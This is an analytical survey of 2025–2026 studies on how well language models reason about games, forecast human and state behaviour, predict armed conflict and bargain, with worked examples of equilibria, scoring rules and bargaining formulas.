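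Kader and Lee changed the multiplier from two-thirds to four-thirds, so the best guesses rise from 50 to 67 to 89 and reach the maximum of 100 at the third step. Although this version requires fewer steps of reasoning, o1-preview's estimated reasoning depth fell from 4.42 steps to 0.95, and the other five models' depth fell to zero. Kader and Lee suggest that the models' training text mostly covered versions in which the numbers go down.

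Training text is a plausible cause, but people also did badly on this version, averaging only 0.36 steps. When groups of the same model played ten rounds and were shown the average after each, all but Gemini 1.5 Flash moved up to the equilibrium. So a poor first answer did not mean a model couldn't reason upward.

The largest drop appears in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, by Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026). They tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, on textbook games and on unnamed games with random payoffs in which one player's gain was the other's loss. The model got every textbook game right. On the random games, even counting the best of four attempts, it came close to an equilibrium in only 34% of games with two options per player, 18% with three and 2% with five. A crude rule, choosing the option whose worst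 result is least bad, solved 72% of the smallest games. Adding three solved examples to the prompt made the model worse, which Nie and colleagues take as a sign that it was matching templates.

However, the model had to give exact probabilities for both players in a fixed data format, with no written working. Few economists could find the equilibrium of a five-by-five table without working it out on paper. Random tables can also require mixed strategies, whereas the prisoner's dilemma has a single best action, so the test changed the difficulty of the games as well as their familiarity. The result shows that a small model had not learned to solve such games in one pass, but not what a large model can do when it has room to reason.

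### Keeping the name and changing the payoffs

A better test of recall changes a famous problem so that its well-known answer is wrong. In the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects can each cooperate by staying silent or defect by confessing. The right-hand column below keeps this story and its labels and changes only the numbers.

| What happens to a player | Prisoner's dilemma | Altered game |
|---|---|---|
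| Defects while the other cooperates | 5 | 3 |
| Cooperates, and so does the other | 3 | 5 |
| Defects, and so does the other | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperates while the other defects | 0 | 1 |

In the original Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is always better because it earns 5 against a cooperator, where cooperating earns 3, and 1 against a defector, where cooperating earns 0. The altered game swaps the payoffs for cooperating and defecting, so cooperating is always better. If a model told to maximize its own payoff still defects, it is relying on the game's name instead of the payoffs.

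A model can also pass this test just because post-training made it cooperative in general. Such a model would cooperate under either set of numbers, so researchers need to run both versions and see whether its choice changes.

There is evidence that naming a game can push models toward cooperation. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos looked for the cause inside the models in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026). According to *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (2026), they found that the wording of the named prisoner's dilemma activates a group of components that suppresses equilibrium play, and that neutral labels do not. This effect doesn't always make models cooperate. Llama-3-8B, the model they examined most closely, favored defection on all 100 test prompts, though with an average probability of only 0.61.

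In *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026) changed the labels and payoffs of repeated games separately. They tested models from 2024 and 2025, including several versions of Claude, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large. When they kept the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma but used labels from another game, the stronger models played much as before, while Mistral Large became less consistent and took longer to work out its opponent's strategy.

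Replacing the payoffs with those of the stag hunt revealed larger differences between models. In the stag hunt, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but a hunter who tries it alone gets nothing and would have done better catching a hare. Many models moved toward cooperation, and their totals often approached the maximum. Several started with the safe option and switched later. DeepSeek-R1 and the Claude 4 models stayed cautious and often failed to take full advantage of the new payoffs.

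That caution doesn't prove recall, because hunting hare is sensible for anyone who doubts that the other player will hunt stag. That explanation doesn't work for the altered game in the table. Cooperation in the stag hunt isn't strong evidence of reasoning either, because many pairs of models already cooperated almost all the time under the original payoffs. They could do well without noticing that the payoffs had changed.

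Rock-paper-scissors gives a clearer result, because the textbook answer of playing each option a third of the time is wrong when the prizes are unequal. Suppose the loser gives the winner 3 points when rock beats scissors and 1 point for any other win. At equilibrium, players choose paper 60% of the time and rock and scissors 20% each, because the larger prize makes rock tempting and paper beats rock. A player who sticks to equal thirds loses an average of two-thirds of a point per round to someone who always plays rock. When Georgousis and colleagues changed the payoffs, stronger models adapted better, but many stayed close to equal thirds.

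### Following one's own prize

Models from late 2026 still struggle with games in which a player must allow for the other side's incentives. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, gave six of them a lopsided version of matching pennies. They included GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one version, Row chooses Top or Bottom, and Column chooses Left or Right:

| | Left | Right |
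|---|---|---|
| Top | Row $80, Column $10 | Row $10, Column $20 |
| Bottom | Row $10, Column $20 | Row $20, Column $10 |

At equilibrium, Row plays Top exactly half the time, however large its own prize is, and Column plays Left one time in eight. The $80 prize makes Top look attractive, but if Row chose Top more than half the time, Column would do best by always choosing Right.

With reasoning turned on, the six models chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of their answers. People chose it 96% of the time in the original experiment. The models might be imitating people, but a single step of level-k reasoning also leads to Top, because against an opponent who chooses at random, Top earns $45 on average and Bottom earns $15.

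Top can also be the right choice. When GPT-6 Luna played Column, it chose Left 23% of the time, well above one in eight. Against that opponent, Top would earn about $26 and Bottom about $18. Top becomes a bad choice against an opponent who has learned to expect it, because that opponent will always play Right and Row will earn only $10.

Foster also found a case where equilibrium scoring would have been misleading. In versions where the top prize was only twice the smallest prize, the equilibrium was still to choose Top half the time, and Gemma 4 did exactly that. It did so because it chose whichever option the prompt listed first in all 1,440 trials, and Foster had listed each option first in half of them.

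### Games that nobody has published

A model may still recognize a game after its labels are changed. Tic-tac-toe, for example, can be restated as a game in which players take turns picking numbers from 1 to 9 and try to collect three that add up to 15. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) describes an experiment with disguised rules of this general kind. Models often identified the original game when the disguise was mild. They recognized it much less often under heavier disguises, yet most of them played about as well as before, which memorized positions alone can't explain.

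Zhang and Sarkar designed games to stop models from relying on recall of published answers. In their altered 11–20 game, players ask for 50 to 70, and the main bonus goes to a request exactly 2 below the opponent's, so the requests at successive levels of reasoning are 70, 68, 66 and so on. Because a model could still succeed by subtracting 2 each time, they also put five players in a ring, with one bonus for asking for 3 less than the neighbor on the left and a smaller one for asking for 7 more than the neighbor on the right. The correct requests at successive levels then go both down and up: 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13.

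Zhang and Sarkar told four models how deeply their opponents reasoned, up to nine levels. In the ring game, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen 3.6 27B gave the exact answer in about 86% of trials, and Gemma 4 31B in 71%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the exact answer in 41% but was within one level in 98%. Its written reasoning showed that it computed the individual best responses correctly and then stopped one step too soon. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that models only retrieve answers, since no published text contained this sequence.

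But the other three models relied heavily on the description of the opponent. When the researchers replaced it with 30 of the opponent's past moves, those models' accuracy in the ring game fell to between 55% and 66%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose to 61%. In a bargaining game, no model gave the exact answer in more than 2.5% of trials.

A single new game can also become famous once researchers publish it. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a program that generates new two-player card games on demand. In one game, each player holds three cards from an eight-card deck. Players bet, may pay to peek at an opponent's card, draw again and, if either has a pair, choose Press, Hold or Bluff. A hand scores the sum of its ranks, plus 3 points for a pair of jacks and minus 3 for each king. Someone who knows poker will find parts of this familiar, but can't look up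 how to play it.

Twelve models played more than 40,000 matches across 50 such games. GPT-6 Astra came first, at 0.72 chips per game above the average, and Llama 3.3 70B came last, at 2.56 chips below it. GPT-6 Astra's lead over the next three models was within the margin of error. The gap between the best and worst models was wider in the more complex games, especially those where a good move depends on what happens later in the deal.

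The researchers could calculate exact equilibria for 27 of the games. Against an opponent playing the equilibrium, the five strongest models broke even and the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. A model can break even without playing the equilibrium itself, just as a player who always chooses rock in rock-paper-scissors breaks even against an opponent who picks at random. The strongest models gave almost the same answer every time in situations where equilibrium play would vary. But Shadarevian and colleagues estimated that an opponent could gain only about 0.06 chips per deal by exploiting each predictable move if the model played the equilibrium everywhere else.

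These results rule out the strong version of the recall argument for the best current models. These models had never seen the games but made few mistakes, and 99.1% of GPT-6 Astra's decisions were as good as any alternative against the equilibrium opponent. They could still have used general lessons from text, for example that betting only on good hands lets opponents infer when a hand is good. Shadarevian and colleagues accept this because they want to measure the transfer of general strategic knowledge.

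Their ranking also carried over to six games of other types, including a market and a negotiation, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten models. The correlation was still 0.90 after controlling for each model's score on LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's preferences between chatbot answers. This suggests that the tournament measures something more specific than being a good chatbot. But mathematical ability, which LMArena measures poorly, could explain success in all of these games.

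### Solving a game without having read about it

Models can now prove research-level theorems, and finding the equilibrium of the 11–20 game takes only a few one-line equations. A model that understands the rules and can do algebra can find it without having read Nash, Arad or Rubinstein. Memory and an understanding of game theory used to be the two main explanations for a correct solution. Now the model may also have worked out the game theory it needed while solving the problem, so a correct solution no longer shows that it learned anything from texts on strategy.

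Nie and colleagues provide some evidence that a model can learn to solve games without explanations. They trained Qwen3.5-9B further on random payoff tables paired with computed solutions, with no stories or theory and only two or three options per player. Afterward, the model's success rate on five-option games rose from 2% to 61%, again counting the best of four attempts. They also got an average of 37% by rewarding the model for getting closer to equilibrium without showing it any solutions, although the result varied widely between training runs. The model had already read a great deal in pretraining, so it didn't start from nothing, but it lacked practice rather than better explanations.

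Some knowledge of strategy can't be derived. A model that calls a threat "credible" in Schelling's sense, for example, has learned the word from someone who used it that way. Facts about how people behave can't be derived either, and they can be worth money. Suppose that 30% of people in the 11–20 game ask for 18. Asking for 17 then earns 17 + 20 × 0.3 = 23 on average, which is 3 more than the equilibrium strategy earns. A model can't calculate the 30% from the rules of the game, so it has to get it from reports of what people did or from playing against them.

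## Can models predict what people and states will do?

Pretraining teaches a model to predict what people did, including their mistakes. Post-training rewards answers that human raters approve of, which can conflict with predicting people accurately. For example, some people turn down a final offer of $15 because the other side has been rude, even though they then get nothing. Few raters would recommend this, but a model that predicts people well has to account for it. If post-training teaches models to predict sensible and fair behavior, base models should predict people better than the aligned models made from them.

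### Base and aligned models as forecasters

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tested this idea on 10,050 decisions that people made in experiments using four kinds of multi-round games. It compared 120 pairs of open-weight models, each with a base model and an aligned model from the same developer.

| Game | The person's choice | Decisions | Base model predicted better | Aligned model predicted better |
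|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over a sum that loses value each round | Accept or reject an offer | 1,788 | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion, in which a seller recommends products of varying quality | Buy or not | 3,180 | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation over the price of one item | Accept, reject or deal with someone else | 1,182 | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma and battle of the sexes | One of two moves | 3,900 | 81 | 13 |

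(In the battle of the sexes, both players want to make the same choice, but each prefers a different one.)

The researchers gave each model the rules and the record of play up to a person's decision, then recorded the probabilities it assigned to the possible next words. Suppose a model gave "accept" a probability of 0.54 and "reject" 0.36, with the rest spread over words that didn't answer the question. Its forecast of acceptance would be 0.54/(0.54 + 0.36), or 60%. The researchers compared models in pairs and counted the one whose forecasts correlated more closely with what people did as the better forecaster. Base models were better in 213 of the 235 comparisons.

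Base models still won about five to one when both models in each pair received plain text, and again when both received a chat format, so their advantage does not depend on the usual practice of giving the chat format only to aligned models. Instructions made little difference either. In bargaining and negotiation, base models won 105 of 108 comparisons with a prompt about what a human would do, and 100 of 106 with a prompt about a selfish player.

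The result reversed where the players had no history. In the first round of bargaining, aligned models won 61 comparisons to 32, but from the second round on they lost 82 to 4. Aligned models also won 57 to 14 (about 4.1 to 1) on a separate set of 2,416 games that people played only once. They won 62 to 28 (2.2 to 1) on choices between lotteries, such as a 60% chance of $10 (otherwise $2) against an 80% chance of $7 (otherwise $1). Lotteries have no opponent, and in this example comparing the average payoffs ($6.80 against $5.80) already suggests an answer.

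Shapira and colleagues explain the pattern by distinguishing descriptive from normative knowledge. They suggest that pretraining teaches a model how people behave, and post-training shifts its predictions toward how people should behave. In the one-shot games, people's choices followed Nash equilibrium fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.62. Aligned models' forecasts correlated 0.41 with equilibrium on average, compared with 0.28 for base models, so the shift improved their predictions. In games with several rounds, people return favors and take revenge, and the shift made predictions worse. If post-training had simply damaged the models, they should have done worse on the one-shot games as well.

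A formula for a common kind of post-training suggests how the shift might happen. If π₀(x) is the base model's probability for a response x and r(x) is the reward for giving it, the trained model's probability is proportional to

π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

where a smaller β lets training move the model further from its starting point. Suppose the base model expects a bargainer to accept with a probability of 60% and to refuse angrily with a probability of 40%. If r/β is 2 points higher for accepting, the weights become 0.6 × e² = 4.43 and 0.4, and the forecast of acceptance rises to 92%.

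The same adjustment alone would barely lower the correlation. It turns base probabilities of 20%, 50% and 80% into 65%, 88% and 97%, which are too high but still in the right order. For an aligned model's correlation to fall sharply, its probabilities have to shift further in some situations than in others, perhaps most where a person would retaliate.

Correlation is also an odd way to score forecasts because it doesn't measure whether the probabilities are too high or too low. A model that gave a 51% chance of acceptance before every acceptance and 49% before every rejection would get a perfect correlation, although its probabilities should have been much closer to 100% and 0%. Forecasts pushed close to 0% or 100% usually correlate less well with what happens, even when they favor the more likely outcome, and post-training is known to narrow the range of a model's answers. Part of the base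 models' advantage may therefore come from the aligned models' overconfidence rather than from errors about which choice people are more likely to make.

The 235 comparisons were fewer than half of the possible 480. Shapira and colleagues dropped a pair from a game if either model put less than 80% of its probability on the permitted answers, or if both models' forecasts had a correlation below 0.3 with people's choices. Base models still won under other thresholds. The remaining comparisons were not independent, since 97 involved models from the Qwen family. The people in these experiments were also playing against language models, usually without knowing it, and may respond differently to another person's offers and messages.

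Even so, a result this lopsided is hard to explain unless base models learn something from text about how people respond to past treatment. The advantage also grew with model size. In bargaining, the median gap in correlation was 0.22 for models with under 3 billion parameters and 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion. The experiment does not show that this knowledge came from reports of bargaining experiments rather than from novels or arguments on the web.

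### Telling a model how people reason

Companies rarely release base versions of their best models, so most people who want forecasts have to use aligned ones. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) tried to improve the forecasts of one aligned model, GPT-4o, by giving it instructions drawn from social science.

Manning and Horton explain their method with the dictator game, in which one person decides how much of a sum to give to another. Suppose people with $20 give away between $6 and $9. A researcher who tries enough prompts will find one that reproduces those figures, such as an instruction to pick a random number from 6 to 9. That prompt is useless if the sum is $5. An instruction to be "self-interested but fair" might produce the same figures at $20 and still make sense at $5. Testing both prompts on more data from the $20 game wouldn't reveal this difference, so Manning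 and Horton tested their prompts on different games.

For their main experiment, they wrote prompts describing players who reason to different depths, as in level-k theory. They then chose the mixture of these simulated players that best matched fewer than 200 human answers from the original 11–20 game. For comparison, they fitted prompts with no relevant theory, including ones based on historical figures and Myers-Briggs personality types. Some of these comparison prompts matched people's answers in one version of the game but failed in others.

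In four new games played with smaller numbers, the theory-based mixture reduced prediction error by 53% to 73% compared with GPT-4o without instructions. In some of these games, it predicted people's choices better than the most relevant published human data did. The prompts without theory, which Manning and Horton had also fitted to human data, often did no better than no instructions, so fitting to human data alone can't explain the improvement.

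For a much larger test, Manning and Horton drew 1,500 games at random from a computer-generated set of 883,320 and had 4,500 people play one game each. The games varied in the permitted numbers, the bonuses and the way players received money. Some rewarded cooperation, and in others one player's gain was the other's loss. On average, the instructed model gave the actions people chose 1.54 times as much probability as uninstructed GPT-4o. If GPT-4o put 20% on an action, for example, the instructed model would put about 31% on it. The instructed model also gave people's choices 1.38 times as much probability as Nash equilibrium did, and 1.48 times as much as the cognitive hierarchy model, a standard version of level-k theory, applied without a language model.

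These ratios suggest that GPT-4o without instructions predicted people's choices slightly less accurately than Nash equilibrium did, so theory made a substantial difference. GPT-4o contributed something too, because the cognitive hierarchy model also assumes that people reason to different depths but predicted their choices less well. GPT-4o could read the rules of an unfamiliar game and work out what a player of a given kind might do.

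However, the researchers supplied the theory. GPT-4o presumably knew about level-k reasoning, which economists have published on for decades, but it did not apply that knowledge well enough when asked to act as a person. The test also covered only people's first attempt at each game, where aligned models do comparatively well. A mixture of fixed reasoning depths does not predict what a person will do after a rival has cheated them.

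### Forecasting wars from memory

Researchers can't run experiments on large samples of states, so they test forecasts of armed conflict against past events. *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 on five countries between 2020 and 2024. Without any news or data, the model had to predict whether the next month would bring escalation, de-escalation, stable conflict or peace, and estimate the number of deaths.

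GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 0.17 for Somalia to 0.75 for Sudan. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often each outcome occurred. The researchers also converted the model's estimates of deaths into the same four labels. The published scores show that this gave every month in a country the same label, so they measure how well a forecaster would do by never changing its answer for that country.

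| Country | GPT-4's own labels | The same label every month |
|---|---|---|
| Somalia | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Ethiopia | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Israel | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Iran | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Sudan | 0.75 | 0.75 |

GPT-4 never beat a baseline that always predicts the most common outcome. Even its best result, for Sudan, has the same scores as a model that gave one label throughout. For Somalia, GPT-4 scored 0.83, the same as the baseline, though Nemkova and colleagues take the score as a sign that it had learned useful general patterns. Some of the months also fell before the end of GPT-4's training text, so it may have already read about some of the events it was asked to forecast.

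The researchers then added a summary of news from the previous three months, measures of its tone, and weekly deaths. Accuracy on the labels fell slightly for Somalia and Sudan and dropped from 0.47 to 0.34 for Iran. GPT-4's average error in estimating deaths fell from 176 to 97 for Iran but grew for Somalia and Sudan. The news did help the model recognize some of the less common outcomes in Sudan.

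We can't tell from the other two countries whether news helps, because their published scores seem to contain copying errors. Ethiopia's scores are identical with and without news. For Israel, every score for GPT-4 with news matches the score for Llama 2, an older open-weight model, without news, so the apparent fall in the error in predicted deaths from 218 to 94 may not be real.

### Does thin news coverage explain the failures?

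Models may forecast some wars badly because they have read little about them. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, measured coverage in 22 countries by dividing the number of English-language news articles by the number of violent or protest events in ACLED, a database of political violence. Israel had 63.9 articles per event, more than 200 times as many as Myanmar, which had 0.29.

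Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o then had to say whether deaths in a country would exceed 130% of their recent level during a given period. Nemkova tested them on 660 cases, of which 132 were escalations. Always answering "no" would be right 80% of the time and catch no escalations, so the study used F1, a score that ranges from 0 to 1:

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

Precision is the share of predicted escalations that happened, and recall is the share of actual escalations that the forecaster predicted. A forecaster that always answers "yes" has a precision of 0.2, a recall of 1 and an F1 (the harmonic mean of the two) of 0.33.

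| Forecaster | Thin coverage | Middling coverage | Heavy coverage | All countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| Statistical model with recent data | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Llama, from memory | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o, from memory | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Llama with event counts | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o with event counts | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

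Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the seven thinly covered countries. GPT-4o answered "no" in all 120 cases from the four heavily covered countries, so it missed five escalations, including Israel's in October 2023. Nemkova concludes that the models sort countries into categories instead of forecasting, and attributes this to uneven coverage in their training text.

The description fits, but the explanation is doubtful. Llama also answered "yes" every month for Ukraine, Sudan, Palestine, Mali, Haiti and Israel, which had moderate or heavy coverage. Its answers seem to follow a country's reputation for violence, regardless of how much coverage the country gets. Also, when the models worked from memory, both had their lowest F1 scores where coverage was heavy, mainly because escalations made up only 4% of the cases in that group, compared with 25% in the thinly covered one. GPT-4o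 had an F1 of zero for heavily covered countries even though it answered 115 of 120 cases correctly.

The conditions also put the language models at a disadvantage. When answering from memory, they were given only a country and a period. A model that hasn't read about a particular month has no reason to answer differently for March than for April, so an unchanging answer isn't evidence of bad reasoning. The statistical model, a logistic regression, was not given the country's name but had eleven pieces of information about the preceding weeks, including the number of deaths and whether it was rising.

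In a further test, Nemkova added three months of event counts to the prompts, and the models' overall scores fell. This is better evidence of a weakness in reasoning, but the comparison with the statistical model was still uneven because the prompts gave numbers of events rather than deaths, and the counts stopped before the weeks that the statistical model used.

The models may have done worse because they predicted that trends would continue. In the countries with thin or middling coverage, a rule that predicted escalation whenever deaths had just risen by more than 30% did worse than always answering "yes". After deaths jump, the next period has to be even deadlier to count as an escalation. Models may learn from text about wars which countries have violent months, but not that a very violent month is often followed by a calmer one.

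### Forecasters with a search engine

Results from GPT-4 and GPT-4o understate what AI can now do. The best forecasting systems, which search the news and combine several forecasts, now predict as well as the best human forecasters.

ForecastBench, a test run by the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute, measures how well models predict events. Some of its questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and others come from databases, including the conflict database ACLED. The research group Epoch AI points out that models can't have seen the outcomes in training, because nobody knows them when the models answer. The test uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast for an event that happens scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, and lower scores are better.

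The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the best models 0.017 points behind superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. That gap was about a year of progress, and the institute expected parity around November 2026. In July, earlier than expected, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information on them, gets forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning.

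Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the superforecasters last made predictions for the test in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the objection is fair. The institute has to estimate how the superforecasters would have done on later questions, and it accepts that this estimate becomes less reliable over time.

A live contest on Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids the problem. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. The professionals' lead had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. People still took the top four places when Wilson ranked everyone individually. An AI system won another Metaculus contest, the seasonal Metaculus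 Cup, for the first time, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, September 2026).

Forecasters have changed their minds as well. Robert de Neufville had written in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. In de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the verdict is that AI systems are now close to human performance. (De Neufville works with a company that makes one.)

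These contests cover many subjects, so their overall results don't show how well the systems forecast wars. Reports on war forecasts tend to feature striking successes. *Hány menekült jön, hol lesz háború?* (Bedő, 2026) describes an AI system called Vico that on February 19, 2026 gave an 89% chance of American military action against Iran by March 31. The attack came on February 28. A system that often gives 89% to attacks that never happen would also produce a few successes like this one, so judging Vico requires all of its forecasts, including the unreported ones.

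A system can also score well by copying market prices. On market questions, ForecastBench gives systems the market's own probability, and Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that by August 11, 442 of the forecasters with enough resolved market questions had done worse than the price. None, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten it after allowing for the number of forecasters tested, so copying a market is a strong strategy for people too. But a model's good score on these questions may reflect the bettors' knowledge more than its own.

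In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) tested four open-weight models, two from OpenAI and two from Meta, on 4,974 questions. The models could not search or see the existing forecasts, which came from markets, crowds of forecasters or statistical models. The best language model's squared error was 25% higher than that of the existing forecasts after those forecasts were corrected for their past errors.

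A worse forecaster can still help, however. Let g be the existing forecast, f the model's forecast, and y the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The combined forecast is

h = g + λ(f − g)

and the best weight for the model is

λ = −E[(f − g)(g − y)] / E[(f − g)²]

where E means the average over many questions. The weight is positive if the model tends to give a lower probability than the market when the market's is too high, and a higher one when it is too low. Suppose the market says 70%, the model says 55%, and past questions suggest a weight of 0.2. The combined forecast is then 67%.

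A more elaborate version of this method reduced the error of the existing forecasts by 3.35%. The improvement is small, but the models couldn't search or see the market's forecast, so they must have drawn on something they had learned in training. They made larger corrections in markets and crowds with few participants. When the researchers showed the models the existing forecast first, the benefit of combining it with the models' forecasts fell by about half, apparently because the models then contributed less of their own information.

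### Facts about wars and how wars develop

A model might learn the facts of a war, such as who is fighting, what they want and how many people have died, without learning how wars develop. That requires learning what usually follows from a given situation, such as whether a stalemate leads to talks, or whether an army that has lost its supply route retreats or attacks. Similarly, a historian of the Sudanese civil war might know every commander but be unable to predict whether the war will get worse next month.

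Facts alone are enough for some forecasts because wars tend to continue. ReliefWeb's *AI model warns of deadliest conflict zones in 2026* describes forecasts from VIEWS, a specialized machine-learning system built by the Peace Research Institute Oslo and Uppsala University. The system predicted the most battle deaths in Ukraine, Palestine and Israel, Sudan, Pakistan and Nigeria. Someone who knew only where the fighting had been heaviest the year before could have named several of these. Predicting whether deaths will rise above their recent level is much harder, since knowing that Ukraine is at war doesn't help.

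Predicting escalation is hard for other methods too. Only about three in ten of the escalations that the statistical model predicted in the 22-country study took place. *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026) uses a similar test with 310 cases from five countries, where always answering "no" would be right 79% of the time. In 116 of the cases, the violence dips shortly before the forecast period, which is misleading. Only 29 are in the easiest category, where the violence already has strong momentum.

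Researchers could separate the two kinds of knowledge by giving a model a country's name without data, then the data without the name, and then Sudan's data under Colombia's name. If its forecasts followed the name, the model would be relying on what it had learned about the country from text. If they followed the data, it would be using some general idea of how violence develops, right or wrong. The 22-country study tested the name alone and the name with a little data, so it can't show what the models would have forecast from the data alone.

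A forecasting system that can search current news doesn't need to remember the facts, so its success depends more on judging what will follow from them. The parity results are therefore better evidence that models know how events develop than any result from tests where models relied on memory, except on questions where a system could copy a market's forecast.

One sign that a model has usable knowledge of strategy is that it revises its forecasts appropriately when news arrives. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites earlier work in which models revised their forecasts too little and inconsistently. It also examines how current models reasoned about the 2026 war in the Middle East as it unfolded. The current models were more reliable on economics and logistics than on politics involving many actors with unclear aims. A blocked shipping route has fairly predictable effects on prices,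 but a government's response to it depends on what that government expects several others to do.

A strategist also needs to predict how others will respond to each move the strategist might make, which is harder still. Such a conditional forecast might predict whether a country will attack if its neighbor calls up its reserves, rather than just whether it will attack. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts first among the challenges that remain now that AI equals or beats top human forecasters on ordinary questions. In *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), models made judgments of this kind about an enemy in simulated nuclear crises.

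Conditional forecasts are difficult to check in the real world. A forecast of what will happen if a state calls up its reserves can't be checked if the state never does so. A state that does mobilize has probably seen signs of an attack, so attacks will follow mobilizations fairly often even if mobilizing deters some of them. A model that learned from this record could correctly predict that war is more likely after a mobilization and still give bad advice about whether to mobilize. Researchers can avoid this problem in a bargaining experiment by choosing the offers at random and seeing how people respond to each, because the offers then don't depend on signs of how the other side will behave.

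## How well do models bargain?

A seller who can predict how a buyer will respond to every price still has to choose a price. In the used-car sale, a dealer has offered $7,500, so that is the seller's reservation value. Suppose the buyer would pay up to $8,500. The range between these figures is the zone of possible agreement. Any price inside it leaves both sides better off than no deal, and its width, $1,000, is the surplus to divide. At $8,300, the seller gets $800 of that surplus and the buyer gets $200. If the buyer would pay at most $7,000, there is no zone of possible agreement, and both should walk away.

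When price is the only issue, one side can gain only what the other loses. When there are several issues, both sides can gain by trading concessions. Suppose a long lease would be worth 10 points to a landlord and −3 to the tenant, while an early move-in date would be worth 10 points to the tenant and −3 to the landlord. If they compromise halfway on both, each gets 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 points. If each gives way completely on the issue that matters less to them, each gets 10 − 3 = 7. Negotiation researchers call this log-rolling, and a bargainer who compromises halfway on every issue will miss the extra points.

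### The cost of waiting

In 1982, Ariel Rubinstein published the standard model of how two parties divide a surplus. They take turns proposing a split. A responder who refuses makes the next proposal, but by then the surplus is worth less. The discount factor δ (delta) is the fraction of value that remains after one round of delay. If δ is 0.9, a dollar agreed one round later is worth 90 cents now.

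Let x be the share that a proposer can secure. A responder who refuses will be the proposer in the next round and can secure x then, which is worth δx now. The current proposer must therefore offer δx and has no reason to offer more, so

x = 1 − δx, which gives x = 1/(1 + δ).

If both sides have a discount factor of 0.9, the first proposer gets 1/1.9, or about 53%. The responder would refuse a demand for 60%, because waiting a round for 53% (worth 47% now) is better than taking 40%. Because this threat to refuse is credible, the proposer doesn't demand too much, and the two sides agree at once.

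Patience gives a bargainer power. If the first proposer's discount factor is δ₁ and the responder's is δ₂, the proposer's share is (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂). A proposer with a discount factor of 0.9 facing a responder with one of 0.4 gets 0.6/0.64, or about 94%.

### Three rounds instead of one

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) tested models on a harder version of this problem. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. They negotiate a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. A buyer with high demand may pose as one with low demand to get the seller to accept less. A buyer whose demand really is low can prove it by ordering slightly fewer units than would be ideal.

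Liang and Xu had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargain against copies of themselves 2,160 times. In theory, a buyer who makes the first offer reveals the level of demand and gets a deal in the first round. If the seller goes first, a buyer with high demand accepts at once, and one with low demand makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts in the second round. The predicted average is 1.25 rounds.

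| | Models | Theory |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations ending in agreement | 98.9% | 100% |
| Rounds to agreement | 2.98 | 1.25 |
| Surplus kept, before the cost of delay | 95.4% | 100% |
| Surplus kept, after the cost of delay | 66.2% | 96.4% |

The models found good contracts but then lost almost a third of the value by taking too long. The size of the loss depends on the discount factors, which were as low as 0.4 for one side in some negotiations. When both sides had a discount factor of 0.9, the models kept 74.7% of the value. A real exchange between two models takes seconds, so Liang and Xu treat the discounting as a stress test rather than an estimate of what delays would cost a company.

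The prompts gave the models both sides' discount factors and the formula, which multiplies profit by δ for every round after the first, so the models didn't need to recall any economics to tell that delay reduced profit. Discounting had some effect on how long they bargained. They averaged 3.39 rounds when both discount factors were 0.9 and 2.63 when the buyer's was 0.4. When Liang and Xu removed all mention of discounting, the average rose from 3.39 rounds to 4.02.

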